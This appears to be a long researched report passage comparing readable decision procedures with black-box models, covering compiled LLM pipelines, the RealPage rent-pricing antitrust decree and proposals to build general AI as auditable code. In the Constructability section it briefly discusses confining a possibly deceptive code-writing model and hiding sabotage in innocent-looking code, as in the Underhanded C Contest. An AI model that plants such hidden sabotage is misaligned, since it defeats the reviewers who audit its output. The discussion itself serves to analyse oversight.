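| Extract, then decide | instructions → model or programmer → program | case → model → facts → program → decision |
| Follow instructions | a person writes instructions | case and instructions → model → decision |

A hotel might use a language model in pricing in one of three ways. The model might write a pricing program once and have no role in setting prices after that. It might read each guest's email and report only whether the guest is attending a wedding, which a price list then uses. Or it might receive the price list in its prompt and choose the price itself. Only the first two designs fix the decision procedure, and the second fixes only the step from the reported fact to the price, because how the model gets that fact from the email is as hard to follow as ever.

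### From a patient's chart to an approval

American health insurers often insist on approving a drug before they pay for it. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, print a program that handles such requests for GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a summary of the patient's chart and returns four facts: whether she has a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, her A1C (a measure of average blood sugar), her body mass index (BMI), and whether the treatment she had to try first has failed.
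2. If the A1C is not between 3 and 20, the program sends the case to a person.
3. If she has diabetes, the program approves the drug. If she doesn't, it approves the drug only if her BMI is at least 30 and the earlier treatment failed. Otherwise it denies the request.
4. The program logs the decision and the version of the rules.

Suppose a patient has a BMI of 32, an A1C of 5.4 and no earlier treatment, and her chart mentions that her father has type 2 diabetes. The program should deny the request. If the model attributes the father's diagnosis to her, the A1C passes the check and the program approves the drug, giving diabetes as the reason. The rules are correct and the program follows them. A range check can't catch the model's mistake, because "yes" and "no" are both permitted values. The opposite mistake could deny another patient a drug she is entitled to, if her chart says "metformin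 stopped, no benefit" and the model returns "no" for failed treatment.

The safeguards in the printed program are also weaker than they look. Its specification requires the BMI to be between 10 and 100, but the code shown checks only the A1C, which the approval rule never uses. Unless the extraction step checks the BMI, the program will classify a patient as obese if a misplaced decimal point turns 28.0 into 280. The logging line leaves out the four facts, so an auditor with only that log couldn't tell which one was wrong. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that checking the format of extracted values doesn't detect plausible but false ones.

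Most of the researchers work for XY.AI Labs, which developed the approach. They give no results for the approval program, but they tested the approach on two other tasks. In the first, the system had to turn each of 400 plain-language requests into the right software command with the right details.

| Measure | Compiled program | Claude Opus 4.5, called each time |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 96% | not reported |
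| Same output when repeated | 100% | 95% |
| Typical time | 4.5 ms | 2,004 ms |
| Cost of a million transactions | $555 | $22,000 |

Without a success rate for the model, nobody can calculate how much capability is lost by using a fixed program instead. The developers caught all 16 failures before deployment by comparing each program's output with a known right answer. A firm would have to prepare such answers for its own work. Writing the program takes 9,600 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and a direct call takes 552, so the program uses fewer tokens overall only after about 17 uses. The generated programs may also be unpleasant to read. They averaged 23.8 on a standard count of the separate paths through code, compared with 8 for human code.

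The second task was to extract data from 5,680 invoices. A program with no model found 20.3% of the key fields, such as the date and the total. A program that called the model for each extraction found 80.0%, the same as the model alone, and did better on the individual items billed (80.4% against 74.5%). Fixing the rest of the procedure therefore did not reduce accuracy, but a fifth of the key fields were still wrong. If errors were independent, a payment rule that used three such fields would have all three right about half the time.

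### How much of an agent's work repeats

A developer can record what an existing agent does and compile the parts that never vary, instead of starting from a specification. In *AUTO*, Jaber and Jaber (2026) recorded 560 steps, running each input at least twice. They counted a step as regular if its output was identical every time, and 87.1% of the steps were. They then tried to turn each kind of step into a program that passed a preset test against the recordings.

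| Step | Recorded | Regular | Compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting support tickets | 80 | 100% | yes |
| Routing requests by policy | 80 | 100% | yes |
| Classifying emails | 80 | 100% | yes |
| Calling an outside tool | 80 | 100% | already a program |
| Extracting fields from text | 80 | 100% | no |
| Setting an email's priority | 80 | 92.5% | no |
| Summarising an email | 80 | 17.5% | no |

The three kinds of step that compiled make up 240 of the 560, or 43%. Field extraction is perfectly regular, but it failed because its outputs were structured records, which the compiler had no way to build. A language model proposed a program that gave the same answer to every input, and the test rejected it. The 87.1% is flattering because Jaber and Jaber, who work for the company that makes AUTO, designed the inputs themselves and used only one model.

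A compiled program also has to recognise cases it wasn't built for. In AUTO, a guard compares each new ticket's spelling with that of earlier tickets and calls a language model if it differs too much. Jaber and Jaber tested this on 300 tickets, with new categories appearing at three points. With a loose guard, the program answered 272 tickets and gave 133 of them (48.9%) a different label from the one intended, including 32 security reports that it labelled as ordinary bugs.

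With a tighter guard and the original agent handling unfamiliar tickets, the system cost less than a sixth of the estimated price of using the agent for every ticket. On previously seen inputs, the system agreed with the agent 96.9% of the time. But the agent could assign only three of the six categories, so 53.8% of the compiled answers differed from the intended labels, a higher share than with the loose guard. Compiling the agent preserved its mistakes, as Zhang's simplified coupon rule did with the network's.

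Nor does AUTO promise anything readable. It produces a file for computers to run, and the method allows a small neural network inside it.

### Solving the choices that recur

A developer who doesn't want to copy an agent's choices can calculate better ones. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, reduce each conversation to a state, meaning the few facts on which the next move depends. They count how often each move leads to each outcome, and put a cost on every move. The best moves then follow from an equation by the mathematician Richard Bellman, after whom they name their systems Bellman language models:

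V(x) = the minimum over a of [c(x, a) + Σ P(x′ | x, a) · V(x′)]

V(x) is the lowest expected cost of finishing from state x. Move a has cost c(x, a) and leads to state x′ with probability P(x′ | x, a). The sum is over all possible next states.

One of their examples is a failed software test at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The failure may be a real fault in the latest change or just chance. If b is the probability of a real fault, the three moves that end the case have these expected costs:

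| Move | Cost in developer hours |
|---|---|
| Dismiss the failure as chance | 2b |
| Undo the change | 1 − b |
| Ask a person | 0.25 |

Dismissing is cheapest when b is below 0.125, undoing is cheapest when b is above 0.75, and asking a person is cheapest in between. Anyone can read this rule, and no other rule is better at these costs, but it still depends on b. Of the 71 cases in which an early version was most confident of a real fault, only 51 (72%) had one. Because 72% is below the 0.75 threshold, the program should have asked a person, but it undid the change. Correcting the early version's confidence lowered the cost from $16.18 to $14.16 per failure. A much simpler rule, which reruns the test once and then asks a person, cost $13.23, although the difference could be due to chance.

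The method did far better at customer support for mobile phones, where language models played the customers. The state records the kind of problem, whether it is fixed, anything preventing a fix, and the next check to make. Within each stage of the support guide, the program starts with the check that has the highest chance of finding a fault per customer turn. For example, asking whether the customer is abroad finds a fault 74% of the time and takes 1.20 turns, so it scores about 0.6. When the state doesn't determine the reply, the language model writes it.

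| System | Tasks solved, of 114 | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model | 31 | 18.4 |
| Qwen with the solved order in its prompt | 69 | 23.1 |
| Qwen with the order and the wording of every message | 99 | 19.4 |
| Program, with Qwen for the remaining turns | 102 | 4.9 |
| Program alone | 90 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 111 | 17.0 |
| Program, with Opus for the remaining turns | 113 | 0.61 |

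Only the program without Opus follows a fixed procedure throughout. It solved 21 fewer tasks than Opus, a difference of 18 percentage points. Adding Opus to the program closes this gap, but then nobody can tell from the code what the customer will hear when the program hands over to Opus.

The exact solution mattered less than the fact that the program kept working through the checks. With the checks in random order, the program and Qwen still solved 97 tasks. Qwen failed 83 tasks on its own, and in 76 of them it passed the customer to a person before making all the checks.

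The second row of the table shows that a readable instruction does not reliably control what a model does. Qwen solved 33 fewer tasks when it was given the solved order than when a program carried out that order. In a separate coding task, the program only suggested when the agent should stop, and the agent followed 6.5% of the suggestions.

Vatsa and Eiers tested their own method, but more carefully than most developers. They froze each phone-support program before drawing its test tasks at random, and published their plan for the main comparisons. They added the tests of the prompt variants and the program alone later. On other tasks, the gains varied a lot. On stock ordering, a program with no model scored 0.625, against 0.538 for the best published method, but they had refined the program while looking at results from the whole benchmark. On coding problems, the state determined only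 15–22% of the agent's turns, and on two retail benchmarks the method brought no improvement.

### What a solved policy gives up

The solver can choose only moves that somebody listed. If a customer needs a replacement phone and the list doesn't include sending one, the solver will never offer it. A language model might suggest it, which is one reason Vatsa and Eiers keep the model for unfamiliar situations.

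The state also omits most of the history, so a customer who has called about the same fault three times this week looks the same as a first-time caller. Vatsa and Eiers prove that if conversations sharing a state never differ by more than ε in the true cost of any move, the policy loses at most 2ε per decision. With ε = 0.1 customer turns and 20 decisions, the total loss is at most 4 turns. But finding ε requires knowing how much the omitted history changes the true costs.

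People who deal with a fixed policy can learn it and exploit it. The phone program transfers a customer to a person only in certain cases, such as a locked SIM card. A customer who learns this and wants to talk to a person can claim that her SIM card is locked. Publishing the rule so that overseers can read it makes this easier.

Extraction errors also remain. The phone program reads messages by matching word patterns. On 95.7% of turns, it correctly determined whether the problem was fixed. Vatsa and Eiers report that the remaining failures came mostly from misreading the conversation or carrying out a step badly.

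### Trees whose questions go to a language model

An ordinary decision tree needs a table of facts, but a language model can answer a tree's questions directly from a text. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) builds trees with questions such as whether a patient's description mentions coughing up blood. The model answers yes or no, and the answer determines the next question.

The method finds a question by starting with a vague one and having a language model rewrite it up to 20 times, using examples that the previous version sorted wrongly. It keeps the version that splits the data into groups with the lowest average impurity, weighted by group size. A group's impurity is 1 − Σp², where p is the share of each class in the group. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have tuberculosis, which gives an impurity of 0.5. A question about coughing blood splits them into a group of 20, of whom 18 have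 tuberculosis, and a group of 80, of whom 32 have it. The groups' impurities are 0.18 and 0.48, so the weighted average is 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.42.

The table gives the best test accuracy for each approach. The trees and the prompting approach used the same four small language models. The fine-tuned networks, BERT and RoBERTa, learned each task from labelled texts and produce no readable rules.

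| Task | Tree | Prompted model | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis or allergic sinusitis | 82.3% | 68.7% | 90.3% |
| Spam | 99.5% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| Attempts to evade a model's safety rules | 98.8% | 94.8% | 99.6% |
| Bank customers who leave | 69.2% | 57.2% | 72.3% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 96.3% | 96.8% | 92.7% |

The only large loss in capability is 8 points, on tuberculosis. On attempts to evade safety rules, the gap is about two of the 249 test prompts. With the larger GPT-4.1, a tree reached 72.5% on bank customers, matching the best network. But picking the best model for each task makes the trees look better. Averaged over the four models, the tuberculosis trees scored 72.8%, below the 78.8% scored by an ordinary tree that uses only which words occur. The developers, several of whom work for the insurer AXA, also ran these tests themselves.

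The trees use at most about three questions per case on average, so an overseer can read the patient's description and answer them herself, which is an advantage over a network. This works less well when a question is vague, such as one in a draft about "severe systemic symptoms". Grari and colleagues warn that the model may still invent answers or give inconsistent ones. Because the model reads the whole description, other symptoms may also influence its answer about coughing blood. This resembles leakage, though a yes-or-no answer can carry little extra information.

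### When fixed rules overrule the model

A program can also correct a language model's decision after the model has made it. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *Policy-as-Skill*, tested this on 600 questions about made-up or simplified workplace policies. A small Gemma model looked up the relevant policy and answered "not allowed", "conditional" or "needs review". A controller, which is a program with fixed rules, could then check the policy's wording and replace the answer. It raised accuracy from 53.8% to 61.2%, but not for every kind of question:

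| Questions | Model's decision stands | Controller may replace it |
|---|---|---|
| What a policy permits | 40.7% | 32.0% |
| Compliance | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Level of risk | 70.7% | 47.3% |
| Conflicts between policies | 40.7% | 100% |

The controller got all 150 questions about conflicts right, but the correct answer to every one was "needs review", so a program that always gave this answer would also score 100%. On the other questions, the controller lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%. Across all questions, it changed 401 decisions, of which 181 became right, 137 became wrong and 83 went from one wrong answer to another.

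Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that fixed rules should overrule a model only where a policy is precise enough to write as a rule. Overall accuracy would have been about 69% if the controller had acted only on conflicts, but that restriction was chosen with hindsight. They also developed the system on the same 600 tasks they tested it on, and a single expert decided the right answers.

Both versions kept complete audit records. An auditor could reconstruct each decision, including the 137 that the controller spoiled.

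### The same answer every time, for reasons nobody can read

A neural network can provide the repeatable decisions that organisations often want. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) describes a system that advises universities when to contact struggling students. It reduces each student's record to 12 numbers, and a network with 624,000 parameters scores five actions, from doing nothing to a call from a tutor. The system always picks the action with the highest score, so the same 12 numbers always produce the same advice. An auditor can reproduce any decision this way, but that doesn't show her why a student got a call.

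Atkinson, of the company Verificate, compared the network with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On day 56 of the course, GPT-4o recommended action for 73% of students, while Atkinson's rule recommended it for 30%. A prompt written to correct this made the model recommend action for too few students. The network agreed with the rule 93.6% of the time, but it had learned from the rule's decisions, and the rule uses final results that nobody knows on day 56. The 12 numbers also came from clean tables, so the test included no mistakes like the one about the father's diabetes.

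A short decision tree trained on the same 12 numbers would be just as repeatable, and the student could read it.

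## Rent-setting software restricted by courts and statutes

Governments have also started to restrict pricing software, but they limit its inputs and uses, not its form. The largest case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords across the United States. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. RealPage settled with the department in November 2025, before trial, so the court never ruled on whether the allegations were true. Under the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage admitted no liability. It pays no damages, Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press.

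### How a neighbour's lease could raise a rent

Prosecutors describe how the software worked in their amended complaint, which appears in the Federal Register's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The description below is their account, not a court's finding.

RealPage collected data on signed rents, discounts, renewals and applications from landlords every night. It used millions of these records to train models of supply and demand, and applied the models to every client of its newest product, AI Revenue Management. For each type of flat in a building, the software picked similar buildings nearby and worked out the range of rents their tenants paid. Landlords advertise asking rents but don't publish what tenants actually pay.

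Suppose one-bedroom flats nearby rent for $1,500 to $2,000 and a building charges $1,700. The software would never recommend less than $1,500, though it could recommend more than $2,000. If the building's leasing falls behind or runs ahead of the forecast, the software recommends a new rent, using an estimate of how many tenants each price would gain or lose. If leasing is on track but the nearby range rises by $50, it still recommends an increase to keep the building's place in the range.

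Landlords could reject the software's recommendations, but accepting them was easier. A property manager could accept many at once, while each refusal needed a written business reason, which went to a RealPage adviser. RealPage also urged landlords to let the software accept its own recommendations automatically, by default up to 3% a day and 8% a week. Rivals' data could still affect the prices of a landlord who rejected every recommendation. The software converted the rent for a type of flat into prices for individual flats and lease lengths. In doing so, it could use data on rivals' expiring leases to raise the price of a lease that would end when many flats were empty. This behaviour was hidden, since a manager who entered her own rent would have had little reason to think that competitors' leases still affected it.

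From 2017 to mid-2023, landlords' final rents for new leases were within 1% of the software's recommendation 40–50% of the time, and within 5% more than 85% of the time. The second figure is weak evidence that the software influenced rents, although prosecutors treat it as a sign of influence. Recommendations change daily and usually can't be far from the current rent, so a landlord who ignored the software might often end up within 5% too.

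The Justice Department alleged that landlords had illegally agreed to share confidential data through RealPage and to use its software to align their rents. It also alleged that RealPage had monopolised the market for such software. Prosecutors quoted the company's slogan, "a rising tide raises all ships", and cited emails in which executives of competing landlords compared their planned renewal increases. Such direct communication would make it hard to isolate the software's effect on rents.

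### Which data the software may use

The settlement is a consent decree, which a court can enforce like any other order. The Justice Department still supported the terms after receiving eight public comments, according to the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026). *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 19 May 2026) reported that a federal judge in North Carolina then approved them. The decree binds RealPage only in the federal government's case, and WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina was continuing its own.

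The decree treats setting a rent separately from training the models that help to set it:

| Data | For the landlord's own rents | For other landlords' rents | For training shared models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised rents and other public data | yes | yes | yes |
| A landlord's unpublished lease data | yes | no, with two exceptions | after 12 months, if the lease has ended |
| Unpublished data on rivals that a landlord types in | yes | no | no |

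One exception covers buildings with less than two years of records. If the owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use another owner's data, but only from a different metropolitan area, and it may not use the same data for competing owners in one area. The other covers landlord surveys from before 30 September 2024, but RealPage may not conduct new ones for its pricing software.

The age limit keeps current rents out of the models. A 12-month lease signed 14 months ago may be used in training, but a two-year lease signed on the same day may not, because it is still running. Once a copy of the database is 16 months old, the decree treats every lease in it as ended, so the two-year lease can be used with eight months left. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), only about 7% of leases run longer than 12 months. The decree allows even old rents to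 be used in training only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer.

The decree allows RealPage's three existing models to learn differences between states but not between cities, and it bars any new model trained on unpublished data from distinguishing places within the country at all. The department justifies allowing state-level differences on the grounds that states tend to be larger than local rental markets. But the decree counts the District of Columbia as a state, so the existing models are still allowed to learn an effect specific to that city.

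Landlords can still enter data about their rivals, which the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, considers a serious gap. In a town with a few large landlords, one of them could collect the others' unpublished plans and type them in. The department says that rents will depend only on an owner's own data and public data, but the decree's definition of forbidden data leaves out whatever a landlord types in. (The institute also believes that RealPage may train its models on such data, which the decree forbids.)

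The institute also found that the decree's wording could allow RealPage to use every client's data to set every other client's rents if "Subject Property" means all buildings rather than one. The rest of the decree and the department's explanation both support the stricter, one-building reading. But the institute has reason to want clearer wording, because the department spent years struggling to enforce a 2010 settlement with Ticketmaster that it had considered unambiguous.

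### Limits on features, and a monitor who can read the code

The decree also changes how the software recommends rents. If a landlord allows recommendations up to 5% above the range of neighbours' rents, the software must also let her allow them up to 5% below it. For a range of $1,500 to $2,000, recommendations could then go as high as $2,100 and as low as $1,425. RealPage must now calculate that range without rivals' unpublished rents. Any cap on daily changes must be the same for increases and decreases. Landlords must choose their own limits for automatic acceptance, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting a recommendation or make it harder to refuse one. The software also may not lower a building's target number of leases, which would push up its rents.

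None of these limits is specific to the feature that spreads out lease endings, which prosecutors alleged could only raise prices. RealPage can no longer feed it rivals' unpublished data, but the limits don't require the feature to lower prices when few leases are due to end.

A monitor selected by the department and appointed by the court will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend that term by up to 18 months. The monitor may inspect the software's code, documents on how RealPage trains its models, and "pseudocode", which the decree defines as a plain-language description of a program's steps. The decree lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four.

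The pseudocode is the closest the decree comes to requiring an inspectable procedure, but RealPage doesn't have to set rents by steps that a person can follow. The decree's definition of training expressly includes random forests, and a plain description of one ("average the predictions of 500 trees") wouldn't show the monitor why a flat's rent is $1,700. She can check whether the program reads a forbidden column of data, which is much easier than working out how it calculated a rent.

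A readable rule can also break the decree. If RealPage's software set rents $20 below the lowest rent a rival had signed that week, anyone could understand the rule, but it would use unpublished data. The decree would allow a neural network that used only the landlord's own leases and public listings.

### Landlords' own software and state laws

A landlord could try to avoid such limits by writing its own software. In a proposed settlement published in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), the Justice Department restricted the data that Cortland, a landlord, could use in its own software. It did so again with Willow Bridge in July 2026, barring the company's own pricing software from using any third party's unpublished data to set rents or train models (Justice Department, 2026). This is stricter than the RealPage decree, which allows old data in training. However, the Justice Department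 adds that data don't count as unpublished merely because people have to pay for them, so Willow Bridge could still buy a detailed market survey.

Other landlords have agreed to pay settlements. Greystar, which manages over 820,000 rental units, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. A judge approved a LivCor settlement of the same size in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). In a separate class action by tenants, Greystar and 25 other companies agreed in 2025 to pay more than $141 million in total.

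These settlements bind only the companies that signed them, but California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more people, that uses competitors' data, confidential or not, to recommend, set, stabilise or otherwise influence a price or commercial term. The law forbids people to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or while coercing somebody else to adopt the price it recommends. Plaintiffs can also start a case more easily, because they no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

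AB 325 doesn't require a readable procedure either. Its definition would cover both a one-page price table and a neural network, if several sellers used it and it drew on competitors' data. It would probably not cover the two sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study, who each trained their own table without any agreement or coercion.

### Whether public data are enough to keep rents high

The RealPage decree rests on the principle that firms shouldn't use rivals' confidential data to set prices. But sellers can keep prices high using only public prices. The pricing tables did this, and so did the hotels, by following a third of each other's price changes.

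The American Antitrust Institute worries that a shared recommendation could raise rents even if no confidential data is involved. If RealPage told every landlord in a city to raise rents by 20%, each would know that its rivals had probably received similar advice, and might feel safe raising rents by 10%.

A shared recommendation could hold prices a little above the competitive level even if nobody punished price cuts, because each landlord may gain too little from undercutting the others. The two hotels from the section on pricing tables have a competitive price of €40. If both raise it by 10%, to €44, each earns €3,344 a night. A hotel acting in its own interest would then cut its price to €41 and earn €3,362, only €18 more. A regret audit would have trouble detecting so small a gain.

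The decree partly addresses shared rules. When a building has too few records, RealPage can estimate demand with an invented curve that uses no lease data, but it may not use the same curve for competing owners in one metropolitan area. But all clients still share the main models. RealPage can combine year-old leases with current local listings from companies such as Zillow. The decree's definition of public data includes the rent and discounts that a leasing office quotes to anyone who reasonably presents themselves as a prospective tenant.

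It is too early to know how the decree will affect rents. The institute wants the department to track rents in the affected cities and reopen the case if they stay too high. The department can seek further measures within five years if the decree fails to fix the problem.

### What the software did to rents

The economists Calder-Wang and Kim studied earlier years in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, a 2024 working paper. They recorded which property managers adopted pricing software and compared their buildings with others in the same markets. Managers with the software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in slumps, which suggests that it helped them respond to demand. But where more landlords used it, rents were higher on average, including in buildings without it. They then tested whether rents better fitted a model in which landlords priced independently or one in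 which software users priced together. The second model fitted better, and they estimated the cost of joint pricing at about $25 a month per flat.

This is better evidence than the case of a landlord who, according to prosecutors cited by ProPublica, raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software, because that figure doesn't account for how much rents rose in nearby buildings. But managers in the study chose whether to adopt the software, and those who did may have differed in other ways. The $25 estimate also depends on the economists' model of how tenants choose flats. Because the software used confidential data throughout, the study can't show how much of the effect would remain with public data alone.

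The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that coordination through pricing software cost tenants in the affected flats an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. That total implies about 4.5 million flats. Prosecutors counted about 3 million using RealPage's two main products, and at the lower estimate of $25 a month, the cost for those would be $900 million a year. The estimates differ so much partly because the council assumed that software users coordinate and then calculated the cost.

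RealPage disputes that its software harms tenants. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, told ProPublica that its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. The company told landlords that access to rivals' data helped them outperform competing properties by 2–7%. Nobody has published a measurement of how much of that gain landlords lose under the decree. If rents had been too high, some of the loss would be money that tenants keep, as with the online retailers studied by Brown and MacKay.

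### The case against new statutes

The Justice Department sued RealPage and the six landlords under the Sherman Act of 1890, which already prohibited agreements to fix prices, with or without software. AB 325's ban on using an algorithm in such agreements therefore adds little, but its ban on coercion goes further.

Broader laws could also hurt tenants if the software lowers rents faster in a slump. Without current local data, a landlord may not notice that demand has fallen and may leave flats empty at last year's rent. The American Antitrust Institute, which wants stricter enforcement, acknowledges that the limits on training data are likely to make RealPage's models worse at predicting local demand.

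New York went further than California with a law that took effect in December 2025. It restricts software that gathers rents from several landlords and recommends prices, whether or not the data are public. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that advice based on public information is protected speech. A rule against all competitor data would be simpler to enforce than the RealPage decree, since an inspector wouldn't have to decide which rents were public. But landlords have always been free to check public listings before setting rents, and it is hard to justify barring a program from using the same listings. The best justification is that a program used by most landlords on a street can move all their rents at once, rather than the rents in a single building.

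## Proposals to build general AI as readable code

RealPage's software and the readable procedures in the earlier sections each do only one job. Some researchers hope to write a general AI system as code that people can read. Such a program would have to contain a great deal of knowledge about the world or learn it.

### Constructability

*Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024) proposes replacing the training of a neural network with ordinary software development. When the system makes a mistake, a language model proposes a change to the code (a pull request), and reviewers accept or reject it. If a program that ranks job applicants began to lower scores for signs that an applicant is a woman, a reviewer could find the line responsible and delete it without retraining anything. The change history would show when the line was added and why.

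The language model that writes the code would still be a black box. Segerie and Gédéon don't assume that it is safe, so they would keep it inside a laboratory and release only the code, after people and other language models had audited it. The released program would not keep learning. They have in mind many specialised programs, such as one for a household robot with separate functions for washing up and walking the dog. They consider a fully autonomous general system too dangerous even if people could read its code.

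Their method allows small neural networks where plain code isn't enough, and they built a prototype that recognises one class of flower. Four networks, each with 960 adjustable numbers, learned to spot petals, disks, leaves and stems, and two tiny ones combined the results. The four detectors were right about 90% of the time. The whole system was right 76% of the time, compared with 92% for a single network with under 1,000 adjustable numbers. That is a loss of 16 percentage points, or three times as many errors, even though the prototype has nearly four times as many adjustable numbers in total. Swapping in a different petal detector caused no noticeable loss, so developers may be able to review and replace parts separately. But a person can read only the diagram that connects the parts, not the petal detector itself.

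To gauge whether plain code could hold enough knowledge, Segerie and Gédéon estimate that someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines each, that makes 100 million lines, the same number they give for Apple's macOS. A reviewer who read one line a second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 14 years to read it all once, so language models would have to do most of the reviewing.

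A commenter on the proposal points to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. The trick often looks like an honest mistake, so an auditor who wants to rule out sabotage has to rule out every bug. Segerie and Gédéon recommend heavy testing and cite the database program SQLite, which has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. But if a program misbehaves only when it reads one particular 64-bit number, random tests will almost never find the fault, because there are about 18 billion billion 64-bit numbers. Segerie and Gédéon also take as a working hypothesis that developers can neglect "deep deception", which fits poorly with their decision to confine the model that writes the code.

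### Stockfish with and without a network

The proposal's best evidence is Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Between versions 1.0 and 10, its code stayed at about 14,000 lines while its Elo rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528. A player rated 780 points above an opponent should score about 99% against them. Stockfish first used a neural network in version 12, so the whole gain came from handwritten code.

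The chess program Stockfish searches through possible sequences of moves and scores each resulting position. The old version calculated this score from chess concepts that experts had written down, with numbers tuned in automatic test games. The new version uses a neural network whose input is little more than the positions of the pieces. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that in 60,000 fast games from August 2020, the network version won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a lead of about 93 Elo points.

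The developers removed the handwritten evaluation three years later. It made up roughly a quarter of the code, and Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* calls it "probably the best of its class" but no longer important for the program's strength. A post on the chess site Lichess, *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, quotes the Stockfish wiki as putting it about 250 rating points below the network, a gap at which the network should score about 81% against it. By version 16.1, the Stockfish project described its approach as fully based on neural networks.

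Stockfish improved enormously without getting longer, but a black box overtook the readable evaluation that experts had refined for years. Losing 250 points might not matter much to somebody who only needs a program that beats every human.

The bigger difficulty is that chess suits this method unusually well. Its rules are exact, so a program can search many moves ahead without knowing anything else about the world. Developers can also run thousands of games to test whether a change helped, which nobody can do with a household robot. *Limits to legibility* notes that even in AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, the search is easy to read but the more important part, a network's estimate of how promising a position is, mostly isn't.

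A program's constant length is also weak evidence that people can follow it. An expert could read Stockfish's 14,000 lines, but each move depends on a search through millions of positions, so the program fails Lipton's test of readability.

### Programs written by GPT-6 Astra

The proposal's other examples of AI-written code are less direct. Eureka uses a language model to write short formulas that reward a robot for good behaviour, but a neural network still learns the behaviour. Voyager writes readable functions for playing Minecraft, but a language model still decides what to write next during the game.

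Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to what Segerie and Gédéon wanted. They gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of simulated tasks and had it write complete control programs, which then ran without the model. After a limited number of trial runs, these programs beat networks trained by trial and error alone on 15 of 16 tasks. One rule that anyone can read, from a StarCraft battle, has a long-range unit retreat when an enemy close-combat unit comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if the long-range unit has just attacked.

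In another set of tasks, the model worked from recorded data, without trial runs. The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Task | Best older method | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a ball through mazes | 62.0 | 176.9 |
| Walking a robot through mazes | 63.0 | 71.7 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 54.4 | 90.2 |
| Running, hopping and walking robots | 80.6 | 59.9 |
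| Tasks for a robot hand | 34.8 | 17.4 |

The programs do well where a person could explain what to do, but they do poorly at fine control of many joints. For one running robot, GPT-6 Astra switched from explicit rules to a statistical method that chooses each action by comparing the robot's state with recorded ones. The code is short, but the behaviour comes from 10,000 recorded steps.

The programs also adapt badly. On four navigation tasks, programs written for a robot that sees 7 × 7 cells of a grid succeeded every time. When Zhang and colleagues changed the view to 5 × 5 cells or to the whole grid, success fell to between 0% and 11%. GPT-6 Astra then rewrote each program once, without trial runs, and success returned to at least 98%. The language model, which nobody can read, therefore did the adapting, while each readable program handled only the situation it was written for.

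### Where a learner keeps its knowledge

A developer could try to put that ability into readable code too, by writing a short program that learns. *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), an essay that describes itself as intuitive speculation, accepts that a fairly short program for intelligence is probably possible, but argues that it would change itself as it learned until it looked like noise. Neural networks already follow this pattern, since a fairly simple training algorithm produces an extremely complicated result.

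The essay also argues that the shortest possible description of the world has no visible patterns, because any visible pattern could be used to shorten it further. This is true, but a developer may accept a longer description to keep the knowledge readable. An encyclopedia, for example, is much longer than its compressed file but much easier to read.

A commenter asks whether the source code contains the fact that tyres are usually black. If it does, it must also contain countless other facts, which would make it extremely complicated. If it doesn't, the program has to learn about tyres. The learning algorithm may be simple and legible, but so was GPT-3's, and that didn't make the trained model legible. Constructability takes the first approach, with 100 million lines of code. Each line might be clear, but reviewers would still have to work out how millions of them interact.

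Other replies concern safety. One commenter points out that a transparent program can still behave unpredictably, especially if it modifies itself. Another thinks that a well-understood design could at least rule out particular failures. For example, if an AI system can't assign extreme probabilities or values, nobody can manipulate it by promising an astronomical reward with a tiny probability. This commenter also warns that understanding a system often just means knowing how it will kill you. The essay similarly concludes that safety depends on what the program optimises, and that a short program may be no safer than a long one that optimises the same thing.

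### What Legg's theorem says about prediction

For mathematical support, the essay cites Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, who studies programs that read an endless sequence of zeros and ones and guess each next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes. The complexity K of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The theorem is

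if p learns every sequence of complexity n or less, then K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n.

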